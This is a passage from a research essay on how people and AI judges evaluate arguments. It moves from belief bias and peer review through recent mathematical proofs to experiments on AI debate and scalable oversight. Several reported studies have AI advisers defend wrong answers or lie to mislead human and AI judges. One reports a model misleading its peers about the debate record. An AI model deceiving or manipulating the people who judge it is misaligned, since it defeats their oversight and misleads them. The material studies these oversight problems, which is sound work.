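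Comparing the inconsistent arguments for the left-wing and right-wing conclusions avoids this problem, because on each topic the two versions used nearly the same sentences in a different order. According to Hedrih, left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave the higher rating to the version that matched their politics. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found a similar division among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration.

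Mercier's defence is that a reader can reject a conclusion without having misjudged the argument. This works well for experiments that measure only whether people change their minds, but less well here, because participants rated the arguments. In the 2025 memory experiment, participants were asked to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion, and their beliefs still affected their ratings more than the quality of the argument did.

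There is a better defence, which Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford developed in 2007 using Bayesian probability. On this approach, a person's odds that a claim is true after hearing an argument are

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the evidence has a strength of 2. A reader who thought the claim 90% likely should now think it about 95% likely, and one who thought it 10% likely should now think it about 18% likely. They agree exactly about the evidence, but if each rates the argument by how convincing the conclusion now seems, their ratings will be far apart. Beliefs can also affect how plausible the premises are, and a reader who doubts a premise has a reason to rate the argument lower even when she follows the instructions.

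So the ratings do not prove that people reasoned badly. Whether or not they did, readers' approval is hard to use as a test of whether an argument is sound, because it largely reflects what the readers already believed.

In both the 2024 and the 2025 experiments, belief raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. People were more lenient with arguments they agreed with, but they discriminated between good and bad ones as well as they did for arguments they opposed. This conclusion depends on the statistics, however. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann analyzed similar data and found no interaction between belief and argument quality when they treated the ratings as a continuous scale. When they divided the ratings into two categories and used the method behind *d′*, they found, unexpectedly, that people with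 stronger beliefs discriminated better.

### From intellective to judgmental tasks

Discussion seems to help less as answers become harder to demonstrate. In Mercier's comparison, groups can do two or three times as well as individuals on logic and arithmetic puzzles. In five studies of less demonstrable tasks (detecting lies, forecasting events, solving biology problems, diagnosing patients and deciding legal cases), groups still did better than individuals, but by at most about 30%. Part of the contrast is arithmetical, because a group cannot do more than twice as well as individuals who are already right half the time.

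Most of these less demonstrable tasks have a true answer. For example, a witness either lied or did not, and the experimenter may know which. But a group member who has spotted the lie may have no evidence that would convince the others. *Group deliberation* cites a 1997 review by Gigone and Hastie, which found that a group's judgments tend to be more accurate than a typical member's but less accurate than the best member's. Under "truth wins", the group would be as accurate as its best member.

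Other factors matter more when argument cannot settle a question. Trouche and colleagues note that for questions about perception or general knowledge, researchers can reproduce a group's answer by combining its members' individual answers and giving more weight to confident people. Mercier reports that in studies of citizens discussing public policy, better arguments generally changed more minds, but repetition sometimes seemed to matter more than quality. However, confidence does not steadily gain influence as argument becomes less decisive. Zarnoth and Sniezek found that confidence predicted influence best on intellective tasks, which have demonstrably correct answers, perhaps partly because confident people are more often right about them.

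Much real work falls between the two extremes. Bonner and colleagues argue that the original conditions do not suit lasting teams whose members have different expertise and whose tasks have many parts. An engineer may be able to demonstrate a calculation to other engineers but not to the team's lawyer, and the team's decision may also depend on a forecast that nobody can demonstrate.

Researchers also have no answer key for these problems, whereas with the bat and ball problem they know which arguments are sound before anyone judges them. For their 1997 test of everyday arguments, Stanovich and West relied on their own intuitions about which were strong and had eight experts in philosophy confirm them. Deans-Browne and Singmann checked many of their arguments by asking 49 people, most of them Democrats, to compare good and bad versions side by side. They classed an argument that concedes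 a point to the other side as inconsistent, but another reader might find it fair-minded. If participants and researchers disagree about such an argument, no calculation can show which of them has misjudged it.

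## How scientists and mathematicians judge work they did not produce

Researchers often judge each other's work without a known correct answer to check it against, whereas psychologists who give people a logic puzzle already know the solution. In *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, Mercier and Heintz (2013) argue that researchers judge each other's work well. They say that scientists reason with the same biases as everyone else, and that science succeeds because its institutions make scientists answer to one another.

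### The case that scientists evaluate each other well

Scientists seem one-sided when they work alone. The psychologist Michael Mahoney gave physical scientists, psychologists and ministers a puzzle in which they had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Fewer than 40% of the scientists found it, and many stuck to hypotheses that the evidence had refuted. Kevin Dunbar observed scientists in their laboratories and saw individuals explain away unexpected results as errors. In a later analysis, he and his colleagues found that scientists blamed technical problems for nearly 90% of inconsistent results.

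In laboratory meetings, colleagues rejected these excuses and made junior scientists think of new hypotheses. Senior scientists tended to go straight to new hypotheses, presumably because they had learned what their colleagues would say. Mercier and Heintz also compare the mathematical demonstrations in Isaac Newton's *Principia*, which he knew his peers would examine closely, with the vague allegories in the alchemical notes he never meant to make public.

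In the historical studies that Mercier and Heintz cite, younger scientists were barely more likely than older ones to accept new theories. The studies do not support the physicist Max Planck's view that a new theory becomes accepted only when its opponents die. Geologists developed plate tectonics in the mid-1960s, it was in textbooks by the early 1970s, and by the end of that decade close to 90% of a sample of American geologists considered it established.

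This is good evidence that scientists accept strong arguments, but judging arguments well also requires rejecting weak ones. Mercier and Heintz offer little evidence that scientists do this, because they think hardly anyone accuses scientists of being gullible. A history of theories that turned out to be right can't show whether scientists reject weak arguments.

The theory also assumes that exchanging arguments makes up for people's tendency to produce arguments for their own side. Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024) tested this with a computer simulation in *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates*. Simulated scientists choose between two research programmes, each with the same number of central arguments, and produce further arguments that attack or defend these. An argument stands if every attack on it has been answered by a reply that itself stands. For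 example, Alfred Wegener cited the matching coastlines of the continents as evidence that they had drifted apart. An opponent could object that the edges do not match, and Wegener could reply that erosion changed them. His argument stands with this reply, but falls if nobody thinks of it. Each scientist prefers the programme with more central arguments standing.

In this model, bias affects only which arguments people produce. Everyone judges the arguments they know of by the same impartial rule, an assumption very favourable to the argumentative theory. Yet biased communities were still worse than unbiased ones at finding the better programme, even though they were less polarized. The damage was smaller when a shared standard filtered out weak arguments, and when the two programmes began with equal support. Equal support plausibly helps because a view with few supporters has few people looking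 for replies to defend it. A simulation cannot show how much bias harms real science, but this one shows that fair evaluation does not necessarily cancel out the harm.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Peer review is a more direct test. Before publishing a paper, a journal asks a few experts to read it, usually alone and without talking to the author. In another of Mahoney's experiments, psychologists reviewed a fake article that either supported or opposed their favoured theory. They were much more critical when it opposed the theory, and even rated the presentation of the data lower. Jonathan Koehler got similar results with other scientists, and found that the gap was wider for vaguer criteria.

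Medical journals have tested whether reviewers catch mistakes by sending them papers with known errors. In a study published in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a paper on a fictitious drug trial that contained ten major errors. The about 200 people who reviewed it found roughly a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In a study published the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who replied found two on average.

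Sara Schroter and colleagues later gave 607 of the same journal's reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training them made little difference. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned this flaw, but fewer than 40% of the other reviewers did.

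So a typical reviewer caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Journals use more than one reviewer, and if three reviewers each independently had a 30% chance of catching a given error, at least one would catch it 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. But their chances are unlikely to be independent, since some errors are harder than others for everyone to see.

The counts may understate reviewers' ability, because someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for seven more. They also do not measure how well reviewers tell sound papers from flawed ones. The reviewers saw no sound version of the same paper, so one who objected to everything would have scored well. Still, most of them could presumably have explained why biased assignment ruins a trial if asked, so their main difficulty was finding the errors rather than recognizing them.

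Mercier argues that written arguments often fail because a lone reader thinks of counterarguments that nobody answers, and he and Heintz explain biased reviews the same way. This could also explain missed errors, because a reviewer who likes the conclusion has no motive to look for flaws. If this explanation is right, peer review is a poor test of the theory, which predicts good evaluation in discussion. But people also do a great deal of important reading alone.

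### A counterexample anyone can check

Mathematics should be easier to judge. According to Mercier and Heintz, mathematicians agree so fully on what a proof may contain that they quickly reach consensus on new proofs, even unwelcome ones. Most leading mathematicians accepted Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem within a few years, although it demolished a research programme central to the field. Three recent cases show how far this holds.

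The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, the map sends any two points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that the map then sends any two points to different places, however far apart they are.

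In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with the AI system Claude Fable. It takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* to the three numbers

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone who knows school algebra can check half of the claim, that the map sends two different points to the same place. If *x* and *y* are 0 and *z* is −1/4, the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). If *x* = 1, *y* = −3/2 and *z* = 13/2, then 1 + *xy* is −1/2, so the first line comes to −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4, and the other two lines come to 0. Checking the other half, that the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, takes some calculus and a page of cancellation, which gives −2.

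In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao called checking the counterexample an "extremely quick verification". He also thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map. For a map of this kind to have a constant Jacobian, up to 1,299 coefficients must vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients that can be chosen freely. At first, this cancellation looked to Tao like a massive miracle. Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation for most of it, though he still had no fully satisfying reason for the last step.

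Mathematicians could thus be certain that the counterexample was right before they understood why it existed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, which is dated the day of the announcement, and others confirmed it independently the same day. The counterexample meets every condition for demonstrability, and nobody had to ask Alpöge or the AI system anything to check it. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, and no single example could prove it true there.

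### A proof that outside experts verified

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to place *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. Erdős used a grid to get slightly more than *n* pairs, and conjectured that the greatest possible number of pairs is *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

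This is also a counterexample, but checking it requires following a proof rather than substituting numbers. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with an infinite sequence of more complicated number systems, and used existing theorems to show that suitable systems exist.

Nine mathematicians checked the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and published a shorter version with their comments. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. OpenAI's researchers asked Daniel Litt to look at the proof because he knew the theory behind the sequence of number systems it uses, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang thought the checking went smoothly because the whole argument fits in a few pages for someone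 with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. He wrote that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer proof.

General mathematical ability was not enough to assess the disproof in detail. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote that he lacked the background to do so. He still said he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation if asked for a quick opinion. His confidence must have rested largely on the judgement of colleagues who had that background, much as people in the Linda experiments accepted an answer on the experimenters' word.

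It is debatable whether the checkers could have produced the argument themselves. Noga Alon pointed out that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed. One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He had thought of using number systems of increasing complexity, but found the idea scary and made no progress. But Melanie Matchett Wood believed the same group could have found the counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as much time looking for it as they spent reading the model's solution. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, because most experts believed the conjecture.

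Gowers and his research group measure the difficulty of a proof roughly by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the reconstruction then takes time *t*, the difficulty is something like 2*ᵏ* + *t*, because an expert without hints could try all 2*ᵏ* possible sets. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is surprising but takes only one bit. Sawin proposed another hint, which was to try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that the full list was fairly short.

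By this measure, the experts were in the same position as people who read an argument about Linda and then wrote it out in their own words. They could do each step but had not thought of combining them. The group even improved the proof. Sawin saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many, and another part of the model's argument was more subtle than necessary.

Human judgement succeeded here, but this is a single case that OpenAI chose to announce. Wood warned that the result does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. She wrote that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she thought mathematicians were not prepared for this.

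### A proof that experts still dispute

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually larger than *c*. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where the primes are 2 and 3 and their product is 6. The conjecture is that if the product is raised to any fixed power greater than 1, *c* is larger than the result in only finitely many cases.

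In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in four papers that run to more than 500 pages. They rely on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which introduces many new concepts. In 2018 the number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with him and remained unconvinced. They objected to a step in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. As they understood it, the step compares quantities measured on several copies of the number line, but these copies can't be matched up consistently, because following the matches round in a circle leads back to the first copy at a different scale. They argued that correcting for this adds a factor so large that the final inequality no longer proves the conjecture.

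Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged structures that his theory keeps apart. A journal run by his own institute published his proof in 2021. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, still treats the objections as misunderstandings. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, thinks the published proof is incomplete because it never clearly establishes that certain structures exist in the variety it needs. But he also thinks that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they can't exist, and that his own work supplies them.

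A Japanese group, Project LANA, has been preparing the theory for computer checking since 2023. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the group was still suspending judgement in July 2026. Many of its members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows, and they did not know whether there was a real gap in the proof or they had not understood the theory deeply enough.

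Woit (2026), a mathematical physicist who describes his opinion as a non-expert's, is less patient in his blog post *Various and Sundry*. He thinks LANA found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had pointed in 2018, and that the journal's referees failed. A reader replied with passages from LANA's report in which the group agrees that the copies do not match up in the way Scholze and Stix described, but does not think Mochizuki's argument needs them to. The group thinks the argument depends on a different claim, which is not obviously false but which the group cannot prove. Eight years after the objection, people who have studied it still disagree about what it established.

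### What separates the three cases

The length of an argument clearly matters to human readers. The Jacobian counterexample takes three lines, the unit distance proof takes a few pages, and Mochizuki's papers take hundreds. Even authors can lose confidence in a long proof. In 2020 Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his own theorems, because he had small lingering doubts and thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. By May 2021 a team had confirmed the part he was unsure of, with only minor corrections.

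But length alone does not explain the abc dispute, because the disagreement comes down to one short step. Reviewers in the planted-error studies had to find the flaw, whereas everyone in this dispute has known where to look since 2018 and they still disagree. Mochizuki has also been willing to answer questions. He spent days with Scholze and Stix and has continued to talk to LANA. This is awkward for the argumentative theory, which predicts that back and forth between people who disagree will favour the better argument.

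Shared definitions seem to matter more. Litt could check the model's proof quickly because it used number theory that he already knew. The step in Mochizuki's third paper depends on when two objects count as the same, and the participants do not agree on what the objects are. Mochizuki explains the step using concepts that his critics say they cannot make precise. Mercier and Heintz list shared beliefs among the things that make argument work in science, and the abc dispute suggests that without them even mathematicians stop reaching consensus quickly. But with only one case of each kind, we cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

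The Jacobian case also shows that readers do not always need an author's answers. When a reader cannot follow a step, answers help if the author can break it into steps she can follow, but not if every explanation raises the same difficulty.

### What computer checking adds

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians write the theorem and its proof in a formal language and check them with software such as Lean.

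Formal verification can remove the problem of length. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper to read, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code is 17 million lines long. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct.

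People checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four ways. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. The code compiled for dozens of people, two separate tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument, so people know that the hypothesis is true without having seen for themselves why each step holds.

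Even when proof-checking software such as Lean has checked a proof, mathematicians still have to read the statement it proves. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version also allows 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A human expert would spot this at once, but the software accepts the statement as well-formed.

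Other statements are much harder to read. A recent formal proof classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of code define its terms, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily think the main theorem had been checked.

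Computer checking also requires someone to write the argument down precisely, because the software cannot supply a reason that nobody has stated. This is why it has not settled the abc dispute. LANA plans to put the disputed points into a form that can become Lean code. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents formalization as a means of communication as well as verification, and sketches code for the disputed step.

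Prose arguments about AI safety have neither a formal statement nor precise steps. Proving that a system will not deceive its overseers would require a formal definition of deception and a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and no library of vetted definitions contains either. A mistake in the definition could also be harder to notice than the one in the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. That mistake made the statement false, so any attempt to prove it would have failed. If the definition of deception left out misleading silences, the statement would become easier to prove, and the software would accept a valid proof of a weaker claim than the one people wanted to prove.

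People would still have to judge the premises, such as an assumption that the system will behave in use as it did in tests.

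## Experiments in which weaker judges assess arguments by people and AI systems

When no software can check an argument, a second AI system might help people judge it by pointing out its flaws. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate between AI systems in 2018. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side would tend to win. Researchers have since tested debate with human and AI judges, on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

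### One adviser or two

In a typical experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question she cannot reliably answer alone. In a debate, two advisers each defend a different answer over a few rounds. In the usual comparison, called consultancy, a single adviser defends one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign this adviser the wrong answer half the time. They measure how often judges pick the right answer with two advisers, one adviser and, in some studies, none.

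A judge who always believed a single adviser would be right half the time. This makes single advisers look worse than they may be in practice, since an AI system may defend the right answer far more often than that. But the comparison is still relevant because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

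### Judges who have not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success for debate. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Human advisers, most of them from New York University's debate team, had the full story and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% with a single adviser. In an average debate, they saw only 3.5% of the story.

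Single advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of their mistakes with a single adviser, judges had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key passage. In a debate, the opponent could quote it. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with stronger AI advisers and tested both human and AI judges.

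| Study | Advisers | Judges | No adviser | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan's team also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges then became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, but it helped single advisers more when they were arguing for the wrong one.

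In both studies, the judges lacked information rather than ability. The questions came from a collection in which everyone who had time to read the story had answered them correctly. A judge with the story could therefore have made the winning argument herself. Without it, she only had to read a genuine quotation and see what it implied. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that without verified quotations, an adviser defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

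According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive results for debate come from experiments that hide a text from the judge. But readers of an AI-written alignment argument might have every relevant document and still be unable to tell whether the reasoning is sound.

### AI judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, separating gaps in information from gaps in ability. In three sets, the advisers had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the advisers saw but was usually a weaker model.

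Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine sets of questions. But when nothing was hidden from the judges, debate helped them little or not at all compared with answering alone. On the questions with a hidden article, judges did better if they could read the article than if they heard a debate about it.

The researchers also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges were then just as likely to believe the adviser when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. They followed wrong choices less often in debates.

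More recent models have done better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult abstract grid puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. In one condition, the stronger model defended its answer. In the other, a second copy of that model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

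Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones, so a judge cannot do well by accepting every answer. The critic mainly helped judges reject wrong answers, because it could point to something specific to check, such as an input that would make a program fail.

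In one of the successful pairs, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and the critic could solve 62.5%. With the critic's help, the judge told right answers from wrong ones about as well as the critic did. This is good evidence that a judge can recognize right answers even when the critic is much more capable, at least on problems where the judge can test a specific objection.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its claims. In the pairs that did not benefit, judges tended to summarise the critic's claims. In one of these pairs, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts when it was given only the defence, but in 31% when it was also given the criticism. There were only five pairs, and the three that benefited were all among the more capable models, so it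 is hard to know whether these conditions or general ability explain the benefit.

Longer exchanges added little. Elasky and colleagues found that the whole benefit came from the critic's first message and that rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. Human judges in Khan's study were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. A single good objection seems to have been enough in these experiments, although Mercier expects back and forth to improve evaluation.

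### People who lack the knowledge or skill

There is less evidence about human judges when no text is hidden, and it is less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. People chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

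Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. Among people who instead talked to a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers conclude that debate improves accuracy and a single adviser does not.

The evidence for a benefit is weaker than this sounds. Going by the percentages, 92 people read a debate, and their initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. If some were guessing, their accuracy would have tended to rise when they answered again, even without a debate. Their final accuracy was not significantly higher than chance or than that of people with a single adviser. It was far below the 88% that Khan's human judges reached when debaters could quote from a story. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Carro's debaters had no verified source to quote, so readers had little to check their claims against.

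Other people in the study read a debate and then discussed it in groups of two to four. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. In the groups that solved the Linda puzzle, a member with the right answer could show the others why it was right, but nobody could do that here because the answer depended on facts that none of them could look up.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied single advisers in more detail. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student.

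In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. Students adopted the adviser's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. The difference could be due to chance, and *d′* is about −0.2, so the students showed no ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. They were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% after it.

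They did better on the first question they discussed, one they had felt confident about. When the adviser disagreed with them, students in the first two experiments accepted 84% of its correct answers and 57% of its wrong ones, for a *d′* of about 0.8. This probably overstates their skill as judges, because anyone who heard a wrong argument had started with the right answer and could compare the two. Students who heard a wrong argument on the fifth question had also started with the right answer, but that did not help them reject it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of an answer know too little to spot a false claim about it.

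The conversations included disagreement and back-and-forth, two of the conditions under which Mercier expects people to evaluate arguments well. However, the students may have cared too little about their answers to defend them. Mercier also lists an interest in finding the truth as a condition, but the adviser had no interest in helping the students find it.

In the third experiment, students had already answered the final question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always defended the wrong answer. The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer to the final question, depending on whether the adviser had been right or wrong on the first four.

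| Final question | Told the right answers along the way? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust a bad adviser only if someone told them the right answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded almost half of them to give up an answer they had been sure of. The adviser's arguments mattered, because other students who saw only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer adopted it less often (17%, compared with 42% after a conversation). This was the opposite of the Linda experiments, where adding an argument had helped people accept the truth.

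Students in the first experiment noticed that a bad adviser was often wrong but could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they gave almost the same rating to the possibilities that it had made honest errors (5.7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). In a fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

### Can language models judge answers they cannot produce?

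Language models often judge answers better than they produce them. In the study of programming and grid puzzles, the stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly judged whether an answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a model that accepted all of its own answers would judge correctly about as often as it solved the problems. But the models did better than that, so they must have caught some of their own mistakes.

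A model may catch its own mistake, for example by noticing that its program fails on a simple input, without being able to recognise a working program that it could not have written. Elasky and colleagues also found that the gap between judging and producing did not predict whether a critic would help, since all five pairs had the gap, including the two in which the critic made no difference.

The reverse can also happen, although the evidence is less direct. When Carro's team used AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 84% of the time by itself and 77% of the time after hearing a single adviser. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48% after reading a debate, but GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. The models that got worse switched from some correct answers to wrong ones when given persuasive arguments. But they only ever chose between two statements, so the experiment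 did not test whether they could write a good answer themselves.

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, came closer to comparing the two abilities within one model. Drawing on Mercier and Sperber, they had a model write arguments for and against every possible answer and then pick the answer with the strongest case. Across nine older models and nine tasks, this method beat both answering directly and reasoning step by step in 38 of the 81 combinations. In others it lowered accuracy. On a test of common sense, Llama 3 70B was right 80% of the time when it answered directly but 75% when it ranked its own arguments. Evidently, a model can be able to answer a question correctly and still rank its own argument for a wrong answer higher.

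### The argumentative theory tested on groups of language models

If people reason well together because each defends one view and examines the others, groups of language models might too. Pecher (2026) tested this in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation from the University of Bath. Four models of very different sizes answered 100 questions designed to catch common misconceptions, then criticised each other's answers and revised their own over four rounds. The models' scores rose and moved closer together. The improvement disappeared when the critics gave irrelevant comments or when each model revised its answers alone.

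Pecher then looked for three patterns that the theory predicts. To test whether models check others' arguments more carefully than their own, he compared models that debated with models that revised their answers alone, using ten of the questions. He counts 18 more correct answers in the debates, an advantage of nine percentage points, though the differences he lists add up to 16. Two of these came from the first answers, before any debate began. The largest model did worse in the debates than alone.

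Even a clear advantage would not have shown that models are stricter with others' arguments, because the debating models received criticism from three others and Pecher instructed critics to point out errors. The comparison shows at most that outside criticism helps. Tsui's experiments with relabelled mistakes test the asymmetry better, and they did show one.

In his second test, Pecher used the same ten questions to see whether good criticism led to good revisions. By his figures, answers were correct about 90% of the time when the criticism supported the right answer, and about 53% when it did not. But easy questions would produce both good criticism and correct answers, so this doesn't show that the criticism changed anyone's mind.

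The third test has the clearest result. Groups of four identical models gained nothing from debate at any of three model sizes, and groups of small or medium models tended to get slightly worse. This fits the theory's prediction that discussion does little for people who already agree. A simpler explanation is that weaker models in a mixed group can copy the answers of stronger ones, while identical models have no stronger model to copy. Claidière and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in people by showing some participants other people's answers without the arguments. Pecher's study has no such condition, and he ran no significance tests.

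His transcripts also include a failure that would be strange in a human group. A few times, one model gradually convinced the others that a different member was a copy of itself, although the debate record plainly contradicted this.

Carro's team found more evidence that variety matters. They had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it, with some judges instructed to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed five models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. So "truth wins" failed among copies of one model, but the correct side had the advantage in mixed panels. Some of this difference may be due to the quality of the models rather than their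 variety, because the mixed panels were more accurate before they read anything.

### Questions without an answer key

All of these studies measured accuracy by comparing judges' verdicts with answers the researchers already had. Nobody has such an answer for a conceptual alignment argument. Researchers could run a debate about whether a training method will produce a deceptive system and record which side the judge believed, but they could not count the verdict as right or wrong. They would have to assume that a form of debate that worked on questions with known answers would also work on this one.

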